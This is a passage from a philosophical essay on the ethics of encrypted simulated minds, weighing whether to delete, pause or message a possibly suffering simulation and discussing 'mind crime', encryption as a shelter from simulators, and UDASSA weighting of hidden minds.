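He can still look for evidence in who built the simulation and why, and in similar simulations whose keys still exist. A story in the comments on the LessWrong link post gives an example of the second kind. Bob gets water on the key to an encrypted mind called Alice and plans to shut her down because she now produces only gibberish. His colleague Debra objects that Charlie, another encrypted mind with the same architecture, has just given a convincing proof that he is conscious. Charlie's proof is good evidence that Alice is conscious too, but weaker evidence of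 whether she is happy, since two people with similar brains can have very different days.

The stranger has several options, and each has different effects depending on what the encryption hides.

| Option | If she is happy | If she is miserable | If the data contain nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the simulation | She loses the rest of her life | Her misery ends | He saves electricity |
| Pause it and keep the data | She loses nothing if someone resumes it | Her misery stops until someone resumes it | He pays for storage |
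| Let it run | She continues to enjoy it | She continues to suffer | He wastes electricity |
| Send her a message | He may alarm her | He may comfort her, but her pain continues | Nothing |
| Add a rule that stops the simulation if she asks | Nothing, unless the rule misfires | She can end it herself, if she is able to ask | Nothing |

Deleting the simulation would stop any suffering in it, but might also wrong someone by killing them. Deletion would be safe if Epicurus was right that death does no harm to the person who dies. But most people think killing a happy woman in her sleep wrongs her, even if she never finds out. Doctors also don't end the life of every patient who can't communicate just because some may be in pain.

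Suppose the stranger thinks there is a 90 percent chance that she is enjoying herself and a 10 percent chance that she is in agony, and counts an enjoyable hour as +1. If an hour of agony is as bad as five enjoyable hours are good, letting her continue is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 per hour, so he should leave the computer on. If agony is 20 times as bad, the value is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 per hour, and he should stop it. People disagree widely about how bad agony is relative to enjoyment, and the encryption prevents him from improving his 90 percent estimate.

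Pausing the simulation is better than deleting it, since pausing stops any misery just as quickly and the simulation can be resumed later. Nobody has proved that her encryption is unbreakable, so a future mathematician might recover the key, find out how she was and ask what she wants. She wouldn't notice the wait. But if nobody ever breaks the encryption or resumes the simulation, the pause is as bad for her as death.

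One reason to send her a message is that she may not know she is in a simulation. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020), in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, suggest that an advanced society might think it unethical to simulate conscious beings who are deceived and cut off from the real world. But if she is content, an unexplained voice could convince her that she is losing her mind, and the stranger couldn't reassure her because he would never hear her questions.

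A message is more useful when combined with a rule. Even without the key, the stranger can make the program respond to what she says if he understands how the program works. He could tell her a phrase that will freeze the simulation, but only if she repeats it a day later, so that she can't end her life by accident or in a bad moment. If the rule works, he preserves nearly all of the 0.9 and lets her escape the agony, however bad it is. He doesn't have to guess how she feels, because the decision is hers.

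The rule won't protect a small child, or a woman in too much pain to speak. For them, he would need a rule that reduces extreme pain directly. That is a riskier change to somebody's brain, because pain also makes people pull their hand away from a hot stove. It is also riskier because he could never check whether he had set the limit correctly.

### Mind crime

Wegloop and Vach use the term "mind crime", from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, for the suspected wrong of running a simulation of a suffering human. They suggest that such a simulation might be ethically equivalent to a happy one, but they don't conclude that running either is acceptable, because nobody knows what experiences either one produces. They also point out that a simulation of suffering could be wrong because of its effect on people who watch it or the intentions of whoever made it.

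The encrypted woman's case raises concerns about her makers' intentions but not about viewers, since nobody can watch her. The technicians melted her key before starting the simulation, so they gave up any chance of checking on her. That was reckless even if she has a pleasant afternoon, just as it would be reckless to lock a child in a house and throw away the key.

Wegloop and Vach warn that people are strongly biased towards believing that their actions cause no suffering when they benefit from those actions, and give the mistreatment of animals as an example. A company that profits from encrypted workers would find it easy to believe that they were content or felt nothing. Once the key is lost and their work is unreadable, the bias may favour switching the computer off, because whoever pays for the electricity would like to believe that doing so kills nobody.

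They also worry that ignoring our intuitions about others' feelings could make us less empathetic. This gives us a reason to be kind to simulations that we can see and hear, but little reason to care about a computer that displays only random digits. If the woman is conscious, she depends on people remembering the argument for her existence, because the screen shows no sign of her.

### Encryption as a shelter

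Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard describe a case in which encryption is meant to protect simulated people, rather than hide victims as in the earlier cases. Alice, a scientist in a simulated world, suspects that its simulators are watching. She creates simulated worlds of her own and runs them on an encrypted quantum computer, so that neither she nor anyone closer to the real world can spy on the people inside. If she could project herself into one of these worlds, she might hope to escape from her simulators.

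Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard think the simulators could get around Alice's encryption without breaking it, because the simulators control the hardware that simulates her computer. They can pause her world, divert the data she is about to encrypt, and feed it into a circuit that doesn't encrypt it. They can also replace her keys and her data. Alice might believe she had reached her shelter when she was really in another simulation under their control, or even, if they were angry enough, in a simulated hell.

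The attack is easiest before Alice encrypts anything. If she encrypted the data and destroyed every copy of the key while the simulators weren't paying attention, diverting the data afterwards would give them only ciphertext. But they could still end her simulation by resetting their computer, or change the encrypted program without reading its data. A stranger who can add a rule to relieve severe pain can also add one to cause it, so someone who can't read the data of Alice's people could still hurt them.

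The stranger has assumed that losing the key was a misfortune, but the woman by the sea might have wanted it destroyed so that nobody could read her thoughts. If so, breaking the encryption to check on her would violate the privacy she chose.

### Giving hidden minds less weight

Some people think that hidden minds count for less. The LessWrong commenter who thought that an encrypted mind's experience shrinks as its key gets longer was using an idea that the programmer Hal Finney called UDASSA. The name combines "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption" (Finney 2005, *UD + ASSA*).

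The universal distribution assigns a weight to every string of bits. *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney's account of the view, defines this weight as the probability that a universal computer will output the string when given a random program. If you choose the program by tossing coins, the probability of getting any particular 10-bit program is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and each extra bit halves the probability. A string that a short program can produce therefore has more weight than one that needs a long program. Under the self-selection assumption, you should regard yourself as a random choice from all moments of experience, weighted in this way.

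Supporters usually imagine that the program has two parts. One describes a world, including its laws and how it began, and the other gives directions for finding a particular experience in it. For the plain simulation of the woman, the directions locate a computer and specify how to read its memory. For the encrypted simulation, they must also include the key. A key of 128 random bits could add 128 bits to the program and reduce her weight by a factor of 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. (Real keys are longer, but a program can generate one from 128 random bits.) If this weight measured how much her pain mattered, it would take that many encrypted women in agony to matter as much as one unencrypted woman.

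The reduction could be much smaller, because the universal distribution depends only on a program's length, not on how long it runs. Since the ciphertexts normally determine the key, the program could try every key until one fits. The search might take longer than the age of the universe, but a longer key hardly lengthens the program. Past a certain point, making the key longer wouldn't reduce her weight any further, contrary to what the commenter claimed. Since the program already describes the world that contains the memory stick, it could also copy the key from the stick before anyone melts it.

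Weighting is attractive for the puzzles in which minds seem to be everywhere, because it would let us ignore minds in rocks without drawing a sharp line between real and spurious computations. The directions for finding a mind in Putnam's rock would have to contain the entire run, so that mind would have almost no weight.

But ease of description depends on things that seem to have nothing to do with pain. A hermit on a remote island may be easier to pick out than a woman in a crowded city. If the description that locates him is 20 bits shorter, his toothache would count about a million times as much as the same toothache in her. The LessWrong commenter also accepted that larger computers contain more consciousness because they take fewer bits to locate, so replacing a computer's wires with thicker ones could make the torture victim simulated on it matter more.

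A supporter can reply that the weight measures how much of an experience there is, not how easily someone could find it. The weights of branches in the many-worlds interpretation also seem strange, yet believers in many worlds use them to decide what to expect. Those weights match how often physicists see each result when they repeat an experiment, but no similar evidence supports weighting encrypted minds by description length. If one plain simulation and 1,000 encrypted ones, each with a different key, contained the same afternoon, each woman who trusted the weights could conclude that she was almost certainly the plain one, and 1,000 of the 1,001 would be wrong.

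The computer engineer Wei Dai, who invented the view, later abandoned it and began to explain why in *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (Dai, 2007). Even someone who still holds the view needs a further argument to apply it to ethics. Finney treated the universal distribution as a theory of what exists and the self-selection assumption as roughly a theory of what we can know, but neither is a theory of what matters. You can use the weights to estimate how likely you are to be an encrypted mind and still think that, if such a mind exists and is in pain, its pain is as bad as anyone else's.

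The size of the reduction also depends on which universal computer we use to measure program length, and the view gives no reason to prefer one over another. If the computer happened to have the woman's key built in, the directions to her wouldn't need to include it, and the reduction would almost disappear.
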